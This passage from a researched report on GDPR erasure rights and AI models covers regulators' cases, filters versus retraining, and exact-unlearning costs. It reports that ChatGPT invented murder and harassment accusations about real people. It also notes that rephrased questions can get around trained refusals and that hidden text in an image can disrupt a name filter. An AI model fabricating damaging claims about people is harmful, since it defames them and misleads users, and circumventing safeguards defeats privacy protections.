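In March, the Garante said it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons. The reasons became available on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. In mid-June, ADVANT Nctm described the Italian chapter as closed for now and mentioned no appeal.

The Garante can still act against developers without a European base, and has done so. It has kept the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek out of Italy, and in July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personalities, €158,000. A news agency report, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, lists the reasons for the fine, none of which concerns what the model had learned: poor privacy information, a late risk assessment, the late appointment of an EU representative and weak protection of minors.

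### Two complaints about false answers

The Vienna-based campaign group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has tried to make authorities deal with the model itself. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all other information about the person.

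That reply matches what OpenAI told the Garante it would do about mistakes it could not correct. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to the DPC in September 2024.

The second complaint, from March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT had invented the crimes, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

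Noyb asked Norway's data protection authority, which applies the GDPR, to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop producing such errors. Fine-tuning means further training on selected examples, so noyb was asking OpenAI to change the model's weights. By then, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people, and it no longer repeated the story. Noyb objected that the false information could still be inside the model.

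It is unclear what OpenAI would have had to erase. The murder story was probably a hallucination, in which case the model held no memorised sentence to remove. An order could require OpenAI to stop the model from making this claim, but that would regulate the model's behaviour, and checking compliance would mean asking it about Holmen in many different ways.

Noyb named OpenAI's American company as the responsible party to try to keep the case in Norway. The Court of Rome's reasoning works against that strategy, because the DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary more than a year before the complaint.

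Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also opened investigations into ChatGPT, and in 2023 the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate them. The taskforce published preliminary views in May 2024. According to a recollection in the Cross-Border Data Forum article, a representative of another authority announced on a call shortly after the Italian fine that its decision on OpenAI was ready. By March 2026, no authority apart from the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. The Court of Rome noted that other authorities had sent their files to Ireland, and some of the investigations may have stopped for that reason.

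### Ireland negotiates

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the DPC is the lead authority for much of the AI industry. If Ines complained about ChatGPT to her own country's authority, that authority would pass the case to the DPC.

The DPC's most forceful action on AI concerned Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI trained partly on posts from the social network X. In August 2024, the DPC asked the Irish High Court to prohibit X from using its European users' public posts to train Grok. It had never used this power before, according to William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report*. X promised the court that it would suspend processing the data, and the proceedings ended in September when X made the promise permanent.

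The undertaking covered the posts but did not require anyone to retrain or withdraw versions of Grok already trained on them. In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used European users' public posts to train Grok. Such an inquiry can end in a fine or an order to change the processing, and that order could in principle cover the model.

The DPC had already opened another inquiry in September 2024, which McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024* lists among the regulator's main AI interventions. The inquiry is about whether Google should have assessed the risks to people's data before training PaLM 2, an older language model. A breach of that duty would not by itself show that the model contains anyone's personal data.

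The DPC relied on persuasion with Meta. In June 2024, the company agreed to pause its plan to train language models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The pause lasted almost a year, during which the DPC asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models. By the time Meta went ahead in May 2025, it had improved its notices and objection forms and added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's outputs. The Cross-Border Data Forum considers the final plan very different from the original.

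The timing of regulators' negotiations with Meta matters more to Facebook users than the size of any fine, because users who object after a model is trained can only keep their posts out of the next one.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) explains why it prefers early contact with companies in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026). It calls its supervision work a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". Companies voluntarily discuss new products with the DPC before they start processing people's data, so that the DPC can influence the design. This work is separate from complaints and formal inquiries.

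According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and AI now accounts for a quarter of its contacts with controllers. Across all subjects, the DPC had 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, including 498 with multinational technology companies, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

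Formal inquiries could never cover that many products, and a change before training is cheaper and more effective than one afterwards. The approach also fits the view in the Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) that innovation and regulation "can and must co-exist". But voluntary talks do not produce a public ruling that Ines could cite against another developer. The September report's chapter of observations on AI has headings for the right to object, data minimisation and children, among others, but none for erasure.

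### A German court lets Meta go ahead

The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia still challenged Meta's revised plan, asking the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction. At the hearing, the Hamburg authority reportedly gave up its thesis about model weights. The court refused the injunction on 23 May 2025, one day after the hearing and four days before training was due to begin.

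They found on a preliminary assessment that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests. Among other things, they took into account that the company would use only public posts and remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private. They agreed with the DPC, which had decided not to block the training.

The judges also had to consider sensitive information about third parties, the kind of data at stake in Ines's case. Suppose a colleague had written about her lymphoma in a public Facebook post. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing health data without an exemption. The Cologne court drew on the Court of Justice's case law on search engines and held that, for people mentioned in other users' posts, the prohibition takes effect only when they ask for their data to be removed.

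That rule works for a search engine, which can remove a link at any time. A request made after a language model has been trained comes too late to keep the post out of that model, and Ines may not know about the post until a chatbot repeats it. The ruling came in summary proceedings, which do not allow a full examination of the evidence, so another court could decide this point differently.

### Erasure orders for ordinary records

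Authorities are much less hesitant when the data are in an ordinary file. In 2025, 32 of them took part in the coordinated action on erasure that produced the survey of 764 controllers. Nine carried out formal investigations, and the others mostly collected information. The European Data Protection Board reports that almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average".

The main text of its report does not discuss AI models. More than half of the responses came from public bodies. Most of the problems were organisational, such as controllers that had no written procedure for requests, did not train their staff or could not say how long they needed to keep data.

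The report also describes earlier orders by national authorities. Hungary's authority ordered an organisation to delete a video of its members in an altercation with the complainant. Malta's authority ordered a car insurer to erase the details of someone who had asked for a quotation but never bought a policy. Finland's authority decided that a person had the right to have their data removed from an internet forum because they had been under age when the messages appeared. In each case, the controller could find the record, delete it and show that it was gone.

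The fines are small by the standards of the AI industry. The Dutch authority fined a company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests, and a Finnish court reduced a parking company's fine from €75,000 to €70,000. Many disputes never lead to a fine. The Irish authority told the European Data Protection Board that it had resolved most of its erasure complaints through amicable settlements.

According to the survey, controllers often respond to erasure requests by anonymising the data, so that they can keep the rest for statistics. Several authorities found that some had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not count as deletion under the GDPR. An AI developer that refuses to change its model's weights, claiming the model is anonymous, would likewise have to prove that claim.

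### The United States has ordered companies to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further than the European authorities. In 2019, it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data for political profiling, to delete any algorithms derived from those data. Three later settlements imposed similar requirements on other companies.

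**Everalbum** ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused it of telling users that it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, when it was on by default for most of them. The company also used faces from users' photos to train face recognition technology that it sold to businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

The settlement, which the FTC announced in January 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts. It also had to delete the "face embeddings" of everyone who had not given express consent. These are lists of numbers that a face recognition system calculates from a picture to compare it with others. Finally, it had to destroy any models it had developed with users' photos or videos.

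An embedding belongs to one face, so Everalbum could delete one user's embeddings and keep another's. The models had learned from all the photos together, and the FTC ordered the company to destroy the models instead of removing individual users from them. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a new model trained without Ever users' data, so it could manage without the old models.

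WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC accused them of collecting children's data without properly informing parents and getting their consent. Under a March 2022 settlement, the companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the unlawfully collected data and any algorithms derived from it. The FTC did not identify a particular model, so it is hard to tell how much they had to destroy.

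**Rite Aid**, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system compared customers' faces with images of earlier suspects. Many of these images were of poor quality, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed innocent customers, accused them in front of others or called the police. In December 2023, the company accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images and any models or algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

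These cases are the clearest precedent for destroying a model because of the data behind it, but none of them involved a language model. Two concerned face recognition systems, which are far smaller and do one job. All three companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the FTC could have imposed the same remedy without their consent. The FTC was also responding to misconduct that affected a whole collection of data, rather than to one person's request for erasure, and it wanted to stop companies from keeping products built on that data.

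That difference would matter greatly if a European authority copied the remedy. The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the affected data. If the same wording applied to Ines's request, a developer would have to destroy a model trained on trillions of tokens because of one newspaper article. An authority would find it very hard to call that proportionate if the developer could offer to block the answer instead.

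## When may a developer block an answer instead of changing the model?

Blocking an answer takes a developer very little work, and OpenAI told the Italian authority that it does this when it cannot correct a mistake. If blocking satisfies Article 17, developers have little reason to make facts in the weights easier to remove. If it doesn't, any developer whose model has memorised personal data needs a way to remove that data from the weights. The GDPR does not mention weights or filters, so lawyers have to rely on general rules, and they disagree about whether blocking is enough.

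### Is there a duty to retrain?

Juliussen and colleagues, whom Grasshoff and colleagues quote, give the strictest answer. They argue that Article 17 entitles people to request full retraining because it is the only removal method with a proven guarantee, and that developers should comply.

The wording of the regulation gives them some support. Article 17(1) requires erasure "without undue delay" and does not mention cost, although Article 17(2), on informing other controllers, does. Article 19 makes an exception for disproportionate effort. Lawmakers evidently knew how to write such an exception but left it out of the duty to erase.

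The CNIL takes the opposite view. It reasons that a request for erasure essentially follows from an objection, and an objection fails if the developer has compelling legitimate grounds to continue processing the data. The CNIL therefore weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm their disclosure could cause the person against the developer's freedom to conduct a business. That freedom depends on how feasible the measure is, how much computing, money and staff it would require, and what environmental damage it would cause.

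Two examples show how the CNIL applies this. In the first, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive and the model has a legitimate use in informing people about what public figures do. In the second, an insurance model trained on real cases reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim. The developer must in principle offer that person a solution.

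Ines is a private person with a sensitive fact to protect, like the insurance claimant, but the model is as expensive to retrain as the one in the first example. Under the CNIL's factors, the developer probably wouldn't have to retrain the model for her alone but would have to do something else.

Ines's strongest argument, and the one the CNIL's reasoning answers least well, is that the developer processed her health data unlawfully. The balance the CNIL describes applies to the right to object. Article 17 lists unlawful processing as a separate ground for erasure, with no exception for compelling interests. If Ines relied on that ground, the CNIL would have to fall back on the general principle in the GDPR's preamble that data protection must be balanced against other fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business.

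The strict reading would be hard to follow in practice, because a developer that received one valid request a week would have to retrain its model 52 times a year, each time to remove a few sentences. Some methods of exact unlearning retrain only part of a model, so the premise that erasure requires full retraining is also too strong. However, a regulator's guidance doesn't bind the courts, so a judge could still prefer the strict reading.

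### The CNIL's conditions for using a filter

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy and treats filters as a substitute. Developers may handle requests together in a periodic training run, but the normal time limits still apply, so a complicated request can wait three months at most. If the developer has not planned a run within that time, or cannot carry one out, it can use a filter until the next run. After retraining, it must supply users with the new version, if necessary under a contract that requires them to update, and should encourage anyone with an older version to delete it.

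A filter can also replace retraining, temporarily or for good, under these conditions:

- Retraining would be disproportionate.
- The developer demonstrates that the filter is "sufficiently effective and robust", which the CNIL explains as meaning that people cannot circumvent it.
- The filter should preferably follow general rules that detect personal data in answers not meant to contain any, and replace them with pseudonyms.
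- If the developer has to use a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights, it should keep the list secure and check whether the blocks make it easier to work out who is on it.
- A developer that supplies its model to other companies should give them the means to apply the filter.

Taken literally, the second condition would rule out every filter in use. Grasshoff and colleagues point to documented ways around such measures and doubt that they can be more than an emergency solution. But on that literal reading, a developer that couldn't afford retraining could comply only by withdrawing the model, and the CNIL says it wants to protect people's rights without preventing innovation. Whether a developer may rely on a filter therefore depends largely on how an authority interprets "sufficiently".

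The promise to act at the next training run works if the developer starts again from random weights, using a dataset without the newspaper article. But many new versions of a model continue from the weights of an earlier one. Grasshoff and colleagues describe models that learn continually as a branching graph, in which each version depends on its predecessors and therefore on all their training data. Such a version may still hold what the old one memorised about Ines.

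A developer also needs the original dataset to retrain a model. The CNIL does not require a developer to keep training data just to handle later requests if it cannot identify the people in the data. Deleting the dataset is otherwise good data protection practice, but the developer can then no longer retrain on a corrected copy.

The CNIL limits its position to the current state of the art and warns developers that, if techniques for finding and removing data improve, they may have to grant requests they can now refuse. Because it finds no current remedy satisfactory in all cases, it asks developers first to anonymise the training data or, failing that, to make sure the finished model is anonymous.

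### "We cannot find you in the model"

A developer may also reply that it cannot identify Ines in its model. Article 11 does not require a controller to keep or collect extra information solely to identify people. If the controller can demonstrate that it cannot identify the person making a request, the right to erasure does not apply unless that person supplies enough information to be identified. Article 12(2) likewise puts the burden of proof on the controller.

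The CNIL accepts this defence for models, except where the person's presence is obvious, such as when the developer built the model to output personal data from its training set. If the developer's tests find nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends that the developer tell the person this.

Grasshoff and colleagues call the defence a potentially "dangerous loophole". They also see a risk in demanding too much searching, because looking for one person's data can mean attacking the model to extract it, which may expose other people's data.

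Article 11 suits a shop that has video of unknown customers and cannot tell which of them is writing to it. Ines's developer knows who she is and only has trouble locating information about her in the weights. If the model responds to her name by mentioning lymphoma, it has already linked the two, and the developer can hardly claim that identification is impossible. The Article 11 defence is much stronger against someone who suspects that the model holds information about them but has no prompt that elicits it.

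### What an authority can order

According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, if an authority finds that a developer processed personal data unlawfully to build its model, the authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. If partial erasure is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. It can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it.

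When authorities assess whether a measure is proportionate, they may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider how the developer could remedy the breach, for which the EDPB gives the example of retraining. A developer facing an order to delete its model could therefore offer to retrain it.

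An order can also affect other companies. Businesses that use someone else's model should check where its training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. National law may be stricter. The EDPB mentions a provision of the Italian data protection code under which nobody may use data processed in breach of the rules.

In a different part of the opinion, the EDPB lists output filters among the safeguards that can help a developer rely on legitimate interests. It warns against confusing such safeguards with measures the law requires anyway. So a filter may help make the processing lawful, but that doesn't mean it satisfies a valid erasure request.

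Some of the other safeguards on the EDPB's list would help Ines more. A developer can wait a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can object while removal is still easy. The developer can let people opt out without giving reasons, or honour erasure requests that meet none of the grounds in Article 17. It can also invite people to report memorised data and the prompts that produced it, then use those prompts to test removal methods.

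### How developers block an answer

The simplest method is a **name filter**, which checks the model's output against a list of forbidden strings as the text appears and stops the answer when it finds a match. A filter for "Ines Maurer" matches only that exact name, so it misses "Ms Maurer, who teaches at the secondary school". It also blocks answers about every other Ines Maurer.

Developers can also use **trained refusals**, which means training the model further on examples where it declines requests for private information. This changes the weights, but it is meant to teach the model when to decline, not to remove the information. The refusal is a learned tendency, so a rephrased question may get around it, as happened when researchers extracted books from commercial models that had at first refused.

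A **classifier** is a second model that uses the question and the draft answer to estimate how likely the answer is to reveal, for example, a private person's illness. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer. A classifier can recognise a description of Ines that doesn't name her, but it also misses some disclosures and blocks some harmless answers. Suppose that 100 out of a million answers reveal someone's health information, and that the classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It would stop 95 disclosures, miss five and block about 5,000 harmless answers, so fewer than 2% of the blocked answers would have revealed health information. Raising the threshold would block fewer harmless answers but let more disclosures through.

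A developer can combine all three, but none of them shows that the information is gone. Grasshoff and colleagues note that such interventions do not meet the technical definition of unlearning.

### The names ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the assistant could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, then stop with an error message when it reached the name. Users soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood, an Australian mayor, had been sentenced to prison for bribery, and had falsely accused Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment. Scorza was a board member of the Garante.

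OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and the company soon removed that block. The names caused no such trouble in OpenAI's interface for software developers. This suggests that the block was a name filter in the ChatGPT application and that the model itself could write the names.

The incident supports the CNIL's preference for general rules over blacklists. The filter affected everyone called David Mayer, and it drew attention to the people it covered, as users speculated about what each of them wanted to hide. It also let outsiders interfere with the service. One engineer put the name in an image in barely visible letters, and ChatGPT stopped when it tried to process the image.

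People who want such a block have usually had to prove they need it. When OpenAI introduced its removal form in 2023, it asked people for the prompts that had brought up their data. Meta's form that year required evidence that its AI models had produced the person's information. Ines could send a screenshot of the landlord's conversation if the landlord gave her one, but someone whose landlord read a similar answer and rejected them without saying why would have no evidence to send.

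### Is blocking like removing a search result?

Developers have a good precedent for leaving information in place and making it harder to find. After *Google Spain*, Google only had to remove links from the results for a person's name. Ines was harmed in a similar way, when the landlord typed her name and got back a summary of her life. A filter can also take effect within days, while a new model may take months.

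But the auction notice that stayed online belonged to a newspaper, not to Google. A developer that blocks an answer still has a copy in its own model, so it can't rely on the newspaper's justification and needs its own for keeping Ines's medical history there.

Removing a search result is also more precise than filtering by name, because a page about another Ines Maurer stays in the results. A name filter would block answers about both women. A classifier might distinguish them if it had more details about the woman it is meant to protect, but the developer would then have to store those details.

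Indirect questions are harder to compare with searches. Asked "Which teacher at this school had cancer?", a search engine would list pages to read, while a chatbot could reply with Ines's name. One could argue that the chatbot may still answer, because the *Google Spain* remedy left searches that didn't use the person's name untouched, but the landlord could then describe Ines without naming her and get the same summary as before.

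The comparison with Google removing search results fails completely for models with downloadable weights. Google controls its index, and its users cannot switch the removal off. Anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without the developer's filters, so only a change to the weights would carry over to downloaded copies. Even then, people who had already downloaded the model could keep using the old version.

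### The Digital Omnibus: a rule for AI training

EU lawmakers may soon settle part of this dispute. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. It would also relax the ban on processing sensitive data. According to a Presidency note from the Council of the EU, this exception would cover developers that end up with such data without intending to process it.

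In their Joint Opinion 2/2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, as White reports. But according to Agence Europe, they favoured the rule on AI training as long as it came with safeguards.

The member states were at first more sceptical than the regulators. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that special rules for one technology would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text dated 15 April 2026 rejected Article 88c, but the Council's rejection lasted about five months.

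Governments had hoped to agree on the whole package in June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and by September a leaked Irish draft had brought the clause back as Article 88bis. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, a European federation of teachers' unions, urged governments to reject the clause. The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but adopted the mandate two weeks later (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The mandate is Council document ST 14756/2026.

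Article 88bis, as Cornelißen (2026) summarises it in *Daten-Omnibus*, allows developers and operators of AI systems and models to process personal data without consent on the basis of legitimate interests. Safeguards and the right to object apply to all processing of this data, whatever its legal basis.

The campaign group noyb argues that this would make AI processing automatically lawful, and that the safeguards merely repeat existing duties. The second criticism is stronger because, as Cornelißen points out, the clause refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interests, which requires companies to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. Ines could still object and, if she succeeded, demand erasure, but she would find it harder to argue that the developer had no legal basis for training on web pages.

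Reports conflict on how Germany voted. Noyb writes that the Council approved the text with Germany's support, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's account is more specific and fits the earlier positions of Austria and Germany. Austria had publicly rejected the compromise on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), and Rijo describes trade secrets as one of Germany's red lines. Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so it may well have voted against the mandate without opposing the clause on AI training.

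None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must still consider more than 1,000 amendments, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes its political camps as far apart. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt a position in February 2027. It can then begin negotiations with the Council, where Lithuania will have taken over the presidency from Ireland.

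### Stray sensitive data

The mandate's rule on stray sensitive data is the most relevant to Ines's request. Under the Council's version, as Cornelißen describes it, training data may contain incidental traces of health data and other sensitive information, but developers may not collect such data on purpose. A developer that finds any must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the developer must keep the data out of the model's outputs and prevent it from reaching third parties.

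This would write into the GDPR itself that a developer may sometimes block an answer instead of deleting the data behind it. If information about Ines's illness got into the training data by accident, she could no longer argue that its mere presence there was unlawful. But once she pointed it out, the developer would have found it and would have to act, without first weighing her interests against its own.

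The duty to keep the data from third parties could matter even more to companies that publish their weights. If a model has memorised information about Ines's illness, anyone who downloads the model receives that information. A developer that knew the model contained such data and could not remove it would find it hard to justify releasing the model.

How often developers could block answers depends on what counts as unfeasible deletion. The Commission's proposal allowed blocking when removal would take disproportionate effort, so a developer could cite the cost of retraining. Cornelißen's summary of the Council text refers to technical impossibility, which is much harder to show because a developer that still has its training data can always retrain if it is willing to pay.

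## What would retraining cost, and can it be made cheap?

A developer that has kept its training data can remove the newspaper article about Ines by training the model again without it. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in July 2024, the computing time alone would cost roughly $46 million to $93 million. Researchers have found cheaper ways to remove data completely, but these work mainly for small models or for data added after the main training run.

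### What exact removal means

Exact unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never trained on the deleted data. Training involves chance, because the weights start out random and the software shuffles the text, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare how likely each possible model is. Let *D* be the dataset without the article, *d* the article, *A* the training procedure and *U* the deletion procedure. *U* is exact if, for every set *M* of possible models,

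P[*U*(*A*(*D* ∪ {*d*}), *d*) ∈ *M*] = P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *M*]

The left side describes training with the article and then deleting it, and the right side describes training without it. Full retraining meets the definition because it discards the old model and runs *A* on *D*, as the right side describes. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one document can affect the weights, does not meet the definition because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, the document's effect stays above zero.

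Nobody can check exact unlearning by inspecting the weights, since different weights can come from the same data. The evidence has to be a record of how the developer trained the model. The definition also applies to documents rather than facts. If a colleague's blog also mentions Ines's lymphoma, a model retrained without the newspaper article can still learn about it from the blog.

### The cost of one full run

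The standard estimate of the arithmetic in a training run, which *UberWeb* (2026) uses to compare models, is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *T*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of training tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the software works out how to adjust the weights. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same total that Meta reports.

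Training the 405B model took 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, according to Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B*, which reproduces Meta's data sheet for the model family. Each chip can perform at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the chips ran at about 35% of their top speed on average. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives the $46 million to $93 million above. At 35% of top speed, learning from one copy of the 400-word article about Ines took about four seconds on one chip.

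Newer models cost more to train. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive single run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023.

The developer would not have to repeat its research, which is where most of the money goes. Final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing in 2024. But the developer would still have to repeat the later training that turns the raw model into an assistant, and test the result again.

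### Waiting for the next model

A retraining run would have to fit within the GDPR's deadline of one month, or three for a complex request. NVIDIA says Meta used more than 16,000 H100s for the 405B model. On 16,000 chips running without a break, 30.84 million chip-hours take 80 days, which leaves ten days of the three-month deadline for finding the article, rebuilding the dataset and doing everything after the main run. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects them to level off at around nine months in about 2027, because developers who would need longer do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Retraining such a model on the same number of chips would take three times as long as the law's longest deadline.

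Developers can spread the cost of retraining by handling many erasure requests in one run. If a run costs $70 million, removing Ines's article alone costs the full amount, but removing 10,000 people's documents together costs $7,000 per person. Waiting until the developer trains a new model from random weights for its own reasons is cheaper still, because the only extra expense is finding the documents and filtering them out. The new model is then exactly what it would have been without them.

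Ines might have to wait a long time, though. No one can tell from release dates alone which new versions were trained from scratch. Older models also stay available. Microsoft's page for Llama 3.1, last updated in December 2025, still listed models whose training data end in December 2023.

### Retraining only one part

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a system in which a deletion affects only a small part of the training. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. With 20 shards, it works like this:

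1. The developer divides the dataset at random into 20 shards, with each document in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models share no information.
3. It feeds in each shard's data in slices and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, before adding the next slice.
4. For each question, all 20 models make a prediction, and the system takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities.
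5. To delete a document, the developer reloads the checkpoint from before the slice that contains it and retrains that one model from there.

If Ines's article is in the fourth slice of shard 7, the developer retrains that shard's model from the checkpoint saved after slice three. The other 19 models weren't trained on the article, so they don't need retraining. Sharding cuts the retraining for one deletion to about a twentieth, and slicing saves up to a third of the rest on average.

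These savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. Suppose *K* deletions fall at random across *S* shards. One deletion misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ. Otherwise the shard needs retraining. Adding up over all the shards gives the expected number to retrain:

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ)

| Deletions in one batch, *K* | Expected shards to retrain, out of 20 |
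|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 19.9 |

With 100 deletions spread randomly over 20 shards, each shard has only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of needing no retraining. Handling the requests one at a time would take even more compute, because 100 single-shard runs use as much as five full ones. In their experiments, Bourtoule and colleagues found that the gains from sharding disappeared above about three requests per shard.

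They argued that real requests are too rare for this to matter, citing research that suggests a rate of around one per million items. But at that rate, a dataset of a billion web pages would still attract about 1,000 requests.

A single request can also affect many shards. If 24 websites carried the article about Ines, deleting every copy would hit about 14 of the 20 shards, and models are most likely to memorise repeated text. Removing duplicates before training, as Meta did for Llama 3, helps. A developer can also group the documents people are most likely to want deleted into a few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this for a company whose users in different countries make requests at different rates, and it reduced the expected retraining further.

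### Why large language models don't use SISA

Using more shards reduces the retraining each deletion requires but leaves each model with less training data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. On two simple tasks, predicting shoppers' purchases and reading house numbers in photographs, deletion became 4.63 and 2.45 times faster, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

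The results were much worse on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster than full retraining, which is unsurprising because the formula predicts they would hit about 17 shards. A single model trained on all the data had the right label among its top five guesses 92.87% of the time. SISA's score averaged about 16 points lower with voting and 12 points lower with averaged probabilities.

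Language models need a great deal of text, so splitting it up would probably weaken them too. With 20 shards, each version of Llama 3.1 405B would train on 780 billion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. At two bytes per parameter, the 20 models would take up about 16 terabytes, not counting checkpoints, and all of them would have to run to generate each token. The developer could make each model smaller, but that would weaken them further.

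The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that such methods "generally break down at modern scale", where even partial retraining costs too much. Another survey, *SoK* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about the trade-off between cheap deletion and cheap training. Some researchers still work on SISA, but one example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), tests it on image-recognition networks.

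### Replaying a recorded run

Exact removal is also possible without splitting the model. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, logged the order of the training examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saved checkpoints. To delete a record, the software returns to a checkpoint from before the record was first used in training and repeats the rest of the run with a blank in its place. In a test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, every weight matched a separate control run that used the same blanks. This guarantee is narrower than Bourtoule and colleagues' definition because it reproduces one particular run with the record blanked out.

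The log takes up little space, but replaying it usually takes a lot of computation. The software can skip only the part of the run before the first deleted record. If *m* deleted records are at random points, they divide the run into *m* + 1 stretches of equal expected length, so the software must repeat *m*/(*m* + 1) of the run on average, which is half for one record and 95% for 20. In the 2.8-billion-parameter test, which deleted 5% of the records, the replay took 52 minutes and the original run took 53.

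A developer could reduce the retraining needed by leaving the documents most likely to be deleted until late in training. In a test on a smaller model, removing records that appeared late in the run required repeating only 41% of the steps. However, these experiments gave existing models some further training on a single chip, whereas Meta trained on thousands of chips at once. A developer also has to set up the log before training starts, so the method cannot help with models already in service.

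### Cheaper removal for fine-tuning data

Exact removal is much more practical for data used in fine-tuning. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' records, including Ines's. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, would have the clinic train a separate copy of the base model on each patient's records. If *W*₀ stands for the base weights and *τᵢ* for the change that patient *i*'s records produce, the combined model is

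*W* = *W*₀ + *τ*₁ + *τ*₂ + … + *τₙ*

Subtracting Ines's term leaves exactly the model the clinic would have built from everyone else's records. Adding up many changes normally makes the model less accurate, so the researchers also store a mask for each data source, marking the weights relevant to that source. They combined up to 2,500 models this way, and deletion took up to 250 times less computing than with other merging methods.

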